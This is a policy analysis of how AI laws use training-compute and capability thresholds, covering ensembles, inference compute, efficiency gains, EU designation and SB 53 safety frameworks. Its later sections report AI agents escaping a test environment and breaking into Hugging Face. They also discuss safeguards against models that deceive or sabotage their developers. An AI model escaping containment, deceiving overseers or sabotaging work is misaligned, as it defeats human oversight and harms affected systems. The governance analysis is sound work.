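Suppose a company trains five general-purpose models separately, each with 4×10^25 operations, and sells a service in which all five vote on every answer. Training the five models took 2×10^26 operations in total, twice the US threshold of 10^26. But no single model crossed that threshold, so under the usual reading of the US laws the company is not a frontier developer.

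The company could instead use a router, a small program that sends each question to whichever model is likely to answer it best. The legal result is the same. The service can answer a wider range of questions well than any single model can, but on each question it can do no better than the best model for it. Unlike the voting system, it can't correct a model's mistake.

The company could also merge the five sets of weights into one model. One method joins them in a mixture of experts and then trains the whole network further. Another averages the weights, which normally works only if the models are closely related, such as five fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In that case, adding up the five models' training totals would count the shared pretraining five times. If the shared pretraining took 3.5×10^25 operations and each version added 0.5×10^25, each model's own total is 4×10^25,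 but the training behind all five is 3.5×10^25 + 5 × 0.5×10^25, or 6×10^25.

| Arrangement | US state laws and FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate models vote | 4×10^25 each, none covered | 4×10^25 each, all five presumed to pose systemic risk |
| A router picks one of the five | Same | Same |
| Five joined in one network and trained further | Probably more than 2×10^26, covered | More than 2×10^26, presumed to pose systemic risk |
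| Average of five versions of one base model | At most 6×10^25, not covered | 6×10^25 if the shared run counts once, presumed to pose systemic risk |

How US laws treat the third arrangement is uncertain because they count "the original training run" and a joined network has five. The natural answer is to add all five, since each shaped the weights the company now uses. But a developer could argue that it modified one preceding model, trained with 4×10^25 operations, and added parts from elsewhere. The result is more certain in the EU because the Commission adds up the compute behind all the weights.

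Each of the five separate models exceeds the European threshold, but only because of the numbers chosen. The gap reappears with smaller models. Five models trained with 4×10^24 operations each add up to 2×10^25, twice the European threshold, but none of them is presumed to pose systemic risk.

The American rule also gives a company a reason to keep its models separate. A short period of joint training could raise the compute count from 4×10^25 to more than 2×10^26 operations, even if customers noticed little difference. Separate models need more computing at run time, because all five have to answer every question, but the law doesn't count that computing.

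### Models and systems in the legal texts

The EU AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. Recital 97, which the European Commission (2025) quoted when it consulted on its guidelines, calls for a definition of general-purpose models "set apart from the notion of AI systems". A model is a component and becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The voting service is therefore a system containing five models, and a model with a search engine and a command line is also a system.

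The Act's duties for systemic risk fall on providers of models. Other duties apply to systems, mostly when companies use them in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure or education. A general-purpose agent with dangerous abilities might fall outside all of these areas. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) calls the Act's use of the word "model" a liability now that systems and agents may be replacing models as significant sources of risk.

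Caputo also considers whether the compute count could include reasoning at run time, and concludes that this would stretch the Act's reference to computation used for training quite far. The Commission's guidelines define cumulative compute widely, which gives some support for a broader count. But guidelines can't extend the Act, and the operations a finished model uses to answer a customer are not training in any ordinary sense.

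Designation is a more promising route, because the Act's criteria for designating a model, in Annex XIII, include the tools to which the model has access. The Commission has also said that models below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of scaffolding. It could therefore designate a model trained with 4×10^24 operations if widely available software made that model as dangerous as a much larger one. The duties would then fall on the model's provider, who may have had no part in writing the software. For an ensemble, the Commission would have to designate each component separately, including some that might be harmless alone.

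California's terminology covers an ensemble more easily than Europe's. SB 53 defines an AI *model* as a machine-based system, in almost the same words that the EU Act uses for an AI *system*, and a voting ensemble fits that definition. The state could argue that the ensemble is a single model and that its training took 2×10^26 operations. This argument has some force, but the phrase "the original training run" again suggests one run and one set of weights. A court would probably hesitate to penalize a company that had counted each model separately, as nearly everyone in the industry does.

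Neither argument applies to a company that builds a powerful system from models it licenses. Because the company hasn't trained a model, it isn't a frontier developer in the United States, and in Europe it is the provider of a system rather than a model.

The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act refers to combinations more directly, but only for developers it already covers. It defines deployment to include making a frontier model available to others for "combination with other software". Adding a new feature can also count as a substantial modification, so a developer that gives its frontier model access to a command line might have to publish a new report.

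The bill also excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For most agents this exclusion would make little difference, because the model chooses the actions and the tools only carry them out. It would matter if a frontier model had merely tidied the wording of a report that a specialised biology program had produced. The exclusion is harder to apply to ensembles. If a frontier model and four smaller models all vote for the same step in a cyberattack, the attack would have gone ahead without the frontier model's vote, so its developer could argue that the model made no material contribution. That reading would allow the developer to escape responsibility by adding redundant models, so a better test would be whether the model helped to choose the harmful step.

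### Inference compute as a trigger

Lawmakers could close the gap by counting inference compute as well. Caputo proposes that regulators monitor it, along with data and new algorithms, as pretraining becomes a less reliable guide to capability. Executive Order 14110 had a second threshold, for computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples. Regulators can easily check a limit on hardware capacity, but they would learn who owns large data centres and little about what runs in them.

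A model's total inference compute mostly reflects how much people use it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, would cause as many emissions by giving 137 million answers as it did in training. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that number in about 3.3 hours.

A threshold based on total computing at run time would cover a chatbot because many people use it, but would miss a customer who uses a lot of computing on one hard problem. As a rough example, suppose a chatbot uses 10^11 parameters for each token and gives two billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, it uses 4×10^23 operations a day and passes 10^26 after 250 days. If one customer has the same model make 10,000 attempts at a problem, with 100,000 tokens in each attempt, that takes 2×10^20 operations, as much as the whole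 service uses in 43 seconds. It costs around $400 at the chip prices and utilisation used earlier.

The number of users matters for a different reason. More users means more chances for misuse, and one fault can affect millions of people at once. The AI Act therefore lists the numbers of business customers and registered end users among its criteria for designation. Regulators can count users directly, so they don't need to infer the number from electricity or chip-hours.

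A computing threshold for each task would fit the problem better, but it would need a definition of a task, and a customer could avoid it by dividing a large job among many accounts or spreading it over several weeks. The amount of computing used is also a poor proxy for capability. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times as fast. Because the stronger setup used less computing, a per-task threshold could have flagged only the weaker one.

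Inference compute may be more useful for supervision than for deciding which companies a law covers. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do at run time, and finds that 15 of them rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. This finding covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would withstand someone determined to defeat it. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the safeguards inside it. Controls outside the model, such as a platform's limits on accounts, can survive fine-tuning, but they have no effect when people run an open model on their own computers.

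Cloud companies could keep the necessary records for inference, as they could for training runs, but it would be harder. A large training run has one identifiable customer who reserves chips for months. Inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs, and checking them means looking at what individual people ask. Ansari therefore keeps training compute as a first screen and adds controls at run time. The screen would still miss the company that assembles five licensed models, unless lawmakers also imposed duties on those who build systems.

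## Which models a fixed compute threshold catches over time

Even as a first screen for single models, a fixed threshold can cover a model that adds little risk or miss one that adds a lot. Both mistakes become more common with time. Developers use more compute each year, which lifts unremarkable models over the threshold. They also find more efficient training methods, which let capable models stay below it.

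### How many models cross the thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, using the proportions in Epoch AI's database for 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs.

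Those proportions explain why the count accelerates. In the historical data, each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range held roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run is ten times the threshold, about 15 new models a year will pass it, rising to about 45 if the largest run is a thousand times the threshold, because that span covers three tenfold ranges. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028.

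| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33, and 22 more uncertain | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10–80) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2030 | – | Over 200 (61–528) |

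Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. The ranges in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) come from two scenarios, one where investment stalls and one where it booms.

The list of actual models, also by Epoch AI, fits the forecast so far. It has 33 models above 10^25, close to what Kumar and Manning's median would be for mid-2025, when the list's newest entries came out. The two above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. But Epoch rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

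There is less evidence from 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, which agrees with the forecast. The law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful above 10^26 that year, fewer than the 12 to 38 that Kumar and Manning expected by December. Their forecast may be too high, but developers publish so little about compute that the firm could easily have missed some models.

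Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker support than a test on new data, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Epoch's forecast uses the same database, so its similar result for the 10^26 threshold isn't independent confirmation.

The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. This omission matters more as the largest models move further above a threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 qualified as notable. On the other hand, the forecasts include models that companies have since withdrawn and Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States.

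*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. That is about one person for every two of the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, and it would be one for every four or five if there were 165. The workload is lighter than these ratios suggest, since many of the models are old and one company may submit similar documents for several of them. But a regulator with so few staff still has to choose which models to examine closely, without any help from a long list of covered models.

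### Cheaper training

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes 5×10^25 after one year, 2.5×10^25 after two and 1.25×10^25 after three. A model trained with that capability after three years is just above the European threshold and far below the American one, but it is no less dangerous than the original model.

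Halving every year is a cautious assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, collects three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly a threefold to fourfold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to a capability that first took 10^26 operations, or about $210 million at the chip prices used earlier.

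| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch's interval) | 1.25×10^25 | $26 million |
| 3× | 3.7×10^24 | $8 million |
| 10× (Epoch's best guess) | 10^23 | $210,000 |
| 50× (high end of Epoch's interval) | 8×10^20 | $1,700 |

The last row is hard to believe, and even the third may be too optimistic about small models. Researchers usually estimate these rates by drawing a line through the models that reached a given test score with the least compute, often only a handful. Companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates the gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates a rate of about 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier leading model falls,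 which is the right quantity for judging a threshold, but the estimate depends heavily on the test scores chosen.

The gains also seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute. Epoch AI reports that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3×10^16. The experiments used far less compute than any commercial model, so applying the pattern at 10^25 is a large extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, progress has been much slower for small models than for large ones. The capable models that a 10^26 threshold misses would then mostly be those trained with 10^25 operations or a little less, and few would be trained with 10^22.

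A company can even build a leading model with a smaller training run than its last one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at coding and search. New post-training methods let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

It is unclear whether GPT-5 passed 10^26. Epoch's list gives 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5, which would put both models below California's threshold. However, the article on GPT-5 guesses that GPT-4.5 took nearly as much compute to train as xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI places at about 5×10^26. GPT-5, OpenAI's main product in late 2025, may therefore not have been a frontier model under California's definition. Epoch expected the next generation to need more compute, so such cases may be rare among the leading companies. They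 are more likely among companies that reproduce last year's best model with less compute.

### Narrow biological models

Some dangerous models are far below the thresholds because they do only one kind of work. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA and can generate new DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the standard formula gives

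6 × 4×10^10 × 9.3×10^12 ≈ 2.2×10^24

That is about a fifth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and a forty-fifth of the American one. Epoch AI looked for biological models above the European threshold and found none that developers had disclosed.

Lowering the threshold would not cover these models, because they would still fail the laws' tests of generality. The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, for example, covers only models designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Evo 2's training compute is well above Europe's lower threshold of 10^23, but the model generates DNA sequences rather than language, images or audio, so it doesn't fit the European Commission's description of a general-purpose model.

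Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the later laws has one. The omission is partly justified, because a user needs expert knowledge and a laboratory to do harm with a DNA model, and a threshold of 10^23 would also cover a lot of ordinary medical research. But Evo 2's developers took the danger seriously enough to exclude viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Under the current laws, the developers of the next such model could include those viruses without triggering any frontier duty.

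### Reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, its threshold has to rise at about the same rate, or the law will soon cover dozens of models well behind the leaders.

A dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $210 million now would cost around $63 million in three years. A fixed threshold that once covered no start-ups would then begin to cover some.

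Growing efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. If the law is meant to cover any model that could help someone kill 50 people, the threshold should depend on the least compute needed to produce such a model, and that amount keeps falling.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose a legislature chose 10^26 in 2023. To keep up with fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs, it would have to raise the threshold to 1.25×10^28 after three years. To keep covering models of the same capability while efficiency improved threefold each year, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7×10^24. The higher number is more than 3,000 times the lower one, and no threshold between them would serve both aims well.

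Even someone concerned only with danger could support raising the threshold, because once several freely available models can give the same harmful help, putting duties on one more prevents little. This argument is reasonable for old and widespread abilities, but much weaker for a new one, because the second or third model to have it may be the first that anyone can download.

### Who can change the number

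| Law | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation from the Department of Technology | Up or down | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Up only | At least every two years |

A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law, and the European Parliament or the member states can block it. Adopting one is much quicker than amending the AI Act. In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for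 companies to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that by February 2026, according to an internal note, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. Work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission uses to designate models below the threshold, was a low priority in the same note. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update. After Illinois passed its law that summer, Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* still gave the threshold as 10^25.

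A panel of independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026 can now give it scientific advice on the question. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a discussion in November about evaluations and several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but doesn't mention the threshold.

The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider factors including inflation, the cost of training, and advances in hardware and algorithms when setting the threshold. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could respond to them only by leaving it unchanged. The bill also doesn't expressly allow the Under Secretary to reverse a mistaken increase, so Congress might have to do it. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication,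 so companies would have warning.

In practice, Europe's rule is the most flexible of the three, though it only helps if the Commission uses it.

### The critics and the case for a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year.

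The gap between the two models is smaller in compute than in parameters. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama, but Meta trained Llama on far more text. By the standard formula, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7×10^23, roughly a fivefold difference. That is still a large gain in under a year, and it supports Hooker's argument that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated.

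Epoch AI adds that the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on how a developer uses it. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which it was probably based on. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. Changing the threshold can't correct for this, because two models with the same total compute may have used very different shares of it for reasoning training.

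Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to both kinds of mistake but focuses more on the cost of covering too much, which she calls a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. She proposes that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, objects more to the form of the rule. The AI Act began as a technologically neutral law about how people use AI systems, and CERRE considers a threshold based on one quantity a significant departure from that approach.

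Defenders reply that the compute threshold is meant to pick out models for further scrutiny, not to measure their risk. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler, two AI governance researchers, who describe it as an initial filter. Epoch AI criticises the threshold but accepts much of this defence, partly because it expects the companies that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most capable models.

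This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, provided that a second stage can exempt those models. Europe's rebuttable presumption provides such a stage, but the American state laws have none. This is less serious because those laws impose fairly light duties on smaller companies.

The defence is much weaker for the models that a threshold misses, because nobody is required to examine them more closely, even if they are dangerous. A threshold used as a filter should therefore be low enough to catch nearly every model worth examining, and should place very little burden on the companies whose models it catches. The current laws attach their main duties directly to the threshold, which is why companies and governments press for a higher one.

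### A threshold tied to the largest run

A regulator could avoid constant revision by defining the threshold relative to the largest model so far. In one version that Kumar and Manning examine, the regulator would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing run, and update the cutoff every three months. If the largest run were Grok 4's, at 5×10^26 operations, the cutoff would be 5×10^25. If someone then trained a model with 3×10^27 operations, the cutoff would rise to 3×10^26.

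Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35. A regulator could use this forecast to plan staffing, but the median is steady partly because their method assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models much as they have in the past. From 2020 to 2023, the actual counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator should expect its workload to double or halve from time to time.

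The rule also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A developer planning a model would not know whether the law would cover it, since a rival's run could move the cutoff before training ends. The largest model also isn't always the best, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show, so a huge but mediocre model would raise the cutoff for everyone.

The most serious problem is that one company's spending on a larger model could exempt another company's model. In the example, a model trained with 2×10^26 operations is covered while the cutoff is 5×10^25, but an identical model is not covered if it is released after the cutoff rises to 3×10^26. If the model can help someone make a weapon, the existence of a larger model elsewhere does not reduce that danger.

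A relative threshold therefore suits duties meant for the leaders, such as an outside audit or early notice to the government. For duties that depend on a particular danger, a legislature could combine it with a fixed upper limit, so that the cutoff never exceeds, say, 10^26. That would prevent a rival's huge training run from exempting dangerous models, but the number of covered models would start growing again once the cutoff reached the limit.

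## Capability tests as triggers

A law could avoid many of the errors of a compute threshold by testing what each model can do. The EU uses such tests to help decide whether a model is covered. The American states decide coverage by compute and revenue, then use capability tests to determine which safeguards a large developer must apply, based on thresholds the developer wrote itself.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

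The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Articles 51 and 52, reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if appropriate tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so they do not first have to be demonstrated.

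Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its test results match those of the most advanced models, without any decision by the Commission. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, like a provider above the threshold. But the provider could hardly know that its model qualifies, because the Act names no benchmarks and doesn't say how many models count as "the most advanced". The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, but until it does, training compute will decide nearly every case.

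The bar set by a relative definition also rises as the leading models improve. Suppose the ten leading models score between 80 and 90 on an agreed test. A model that scores 80 qualifies if the whole group counts as the most advanced, but not if only the best model does. If the leaders all score above 95 a year later, the same model doesn't qualify on either reading, although its capabilities haven't changed. A threshold tied to the largest training run has the same flaw. Europe's presumption reduces the problem, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to be covered however far behind it falls.

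### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or who learns that it will, can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". If the Commission rejects them, the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

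Notifying before training puts a provider at a disadvantage because it has no model to test. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, links the early notice to the planning that training requires. At that stage, the provider can point to small trial models, forecasts, or a design that limits what the model will learn. If a run of 2×10^25 operations then produces a poor model, the best evidence arrives months after the notification, and Article 52 does not expressly provide for late arguments. The article lets providers request reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated, not of models whose providers lost a rebuttal.

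It is also unclear what a provider has to prove. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few rebuttals should succeed. Yet if about 77 models are above 10^25 by the end of 2026, as Kumar and Manning forecast, most of them cannot match the most advanced ones, and their providers could argue that they therefore lack high-impact capabilities. The Commission could answer that the test in Article 52 is systemic risk, which a less capable model with millions of users may still pose. The providers' argument is stronger, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepted it, rebuttals would soon become routine, and it would be better to raise the threshold.

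No rebuttal, successful or not, was publicly known by early December 2026, though one could have happened without being made public. The Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but if it accepted a rebuttal, the model would just be left off the list.

### Designation and alerts

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send one when it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, but an alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

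The Commission has to base a designation on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. The first criteria are parameters, data and training compute, which are of little use where designation is most needed, such as for a distilled model with few parameters and little training compute. Benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, access to tools and the number of users, which come later in the list, matter more for such models. The annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no pass mark, so a provider cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

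A designated provider can request reassessment after six months if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider might argue that the leading models have become more capable since the decision, which would be a new fact directly relevant to the definition.

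No designation of a model below the threshold was publicly known by early December 2026 either. This is weak evidence that no such model qualifies, because the Commission's enforcement powers had applied for only four months and someone has to notice a candidate before the procedure can begin.

### Reach as a separate criterion

Annex XIII also lets the Commission designate a model because many people use it. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a fuller trigger based on reach. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, either through a chat window or through an API, which lets other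 companies' software send requests to the model. Providers above a reporting threshold would report specified measures of use, and the regulator would calibrate the trigger from these.

The case for such a trigger is that some harms grow with use and depend little on how advanced the model is. A slight bias against certain job applicants does limited damage in one firm's hiring software, but it could shut the same people out of jobs across the country if half the employers used the same model.

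Reach is easier to measure than capability, but the proposed definition leaves out people who are affected by a model without using it. If 200 loan officers use a model to assess two million applicants, its reach is 200. A provider may also know only about the business that pays for API access, not the customers who use the model through that business, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open model. Reach is a poor guide to weapons risk, because one capable user is enough. Only some of the duties that follow from designation suit a model that is popular but not very capable. It makes sense to require incident reports for a mediocre model with 50 million users, but less sense to require strong protection of its weights, which few attackers would bother to steal.

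### Developers' own thresholds as law

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own capability thresholds. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do if so. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the developer must follow this framework and must not mislead the public about its compliance. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

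The law sets no minimum for the capability thresholds companies write. Suppose one company has promised strict safeguards once a model can automate part of a cyberattack, and another only once a model can disable a national power grid unaided. If both have models that can do the former but not the latter, only the first company must apply its safeguards, and it can be fined for skipping them. The risk of fines therefore gives companies a reason to write high or vague thresholds. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the legal floor is very low, since a company must adopt a plan but can choose what is in it and change it as needed, as long as it does not break the plan or lie about it.

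It may also be unclear which document is binding. OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to cover both "catastrophic" risks under the California law and "systemic" risks under the AI Act. In February 2026 Nolan reported the Midas Project's view that OpenAI's safety commitments were now legally binding in California. In July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, she called the *Preparedness Framework* voluntary. The California law binds a developer to the framework it publishes under that law, so the older *Preparedness Framework* is enforceable only to the extent that OpenAI made it part of the published framework.

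### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its own policy required at that level.

The argument is about one row of a table in which OpenAI listed risks and the safeguards they require. Under safeguards, OpenAI wrote that a model with High cyber capability requires, among other things, protection against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment, meaning measures to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. That entry contains no further condition. But the neighbouring entry, on the risk itself, refers to models that could get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction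 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when a model has both abilities. It had said the same in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, where it called the existing wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. The company told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that it was confident it complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

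OpenAI's reading is possible, but the rest of the *Preparedness Framework* counts against it. The condition does appear in the same row, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to sabotage anything. However, the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that the company can make in a safeguards report, which is where it shows that its protections are sufficient. Low autonomy was therefore one way to meet the requirement, with evidence and a review, not a reason to skip it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had also said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, well before anyone had a stake in the dispute.

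Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the facts were uncertain. The company conceded in the system card that it lacked a robust test of long-range autonomy. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found the model still producing new results after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. But the model failed every multi-stage scenario set by the security firm Irregular. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it could not keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next.

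OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because nobody had demonstrated it. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards on its own reading. Those safeguards were probably not in place, because OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

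No public ruling has settled the meaning of the disputed row. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies, but the caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

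The July attack led to a similar argument about the higher level, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models involved seemed to qualify. Johnston thought so too on a plain reading, but noted that one version of the test requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that those used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Under the policy's alternative test, a model qualifies if it can carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened, though OpenAI had not defined "hardened" or "novel".

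### Why borderline results are common

Vague wording is only part of the problem. Even with a precise threshold, it would be unclear whether many models meet it, because evaluations measure ability roughly and usually underestimate it.

The GPT-5.3-Codex tests show how much can depend on chance. In one of them, called Cyber Range, the model attacks a simulated network and passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds 5% of the time passes with a probability of

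1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

so two identical evaluations would disagree about half the time. In another test, on known flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the gap amounts to about one challenge. The company uses this test to measure consistency, which was also the quality it had found lacking in the predecessor. If that judgement rested on this test, a single challenge may have separated a High model from one below the line. The Cyber Range results were much further apart, at 80% and 53%, so the designation had better support than this comparison alone suggests.

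Changes to a test's setup can move scores by tens of points, as the puzzle-game results showed, and can also change how models compare. On Irregular's network attack tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% and the older GPT-5.2 scored 100%, but Irregular had run the two models with different software. It concluded that the new model was broadly similar to its predecessors and described "High" as a conservative posture. OpenAI found a clear improvement on its own tests.

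How hard testers try to draw out a model's ability matters as much. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it gave up or asked for hints. A tester who stopped when the model first gave up would have recorded a failure, and one who stopped after a million tokens would have missed what CAISI found after 50 million. OpenAI accepts in the *Preparedness Framework* that any one-time evaluation gives a lower bound on what users may later achieve. A low score therefore shows much less about a model's ability than a high one does.

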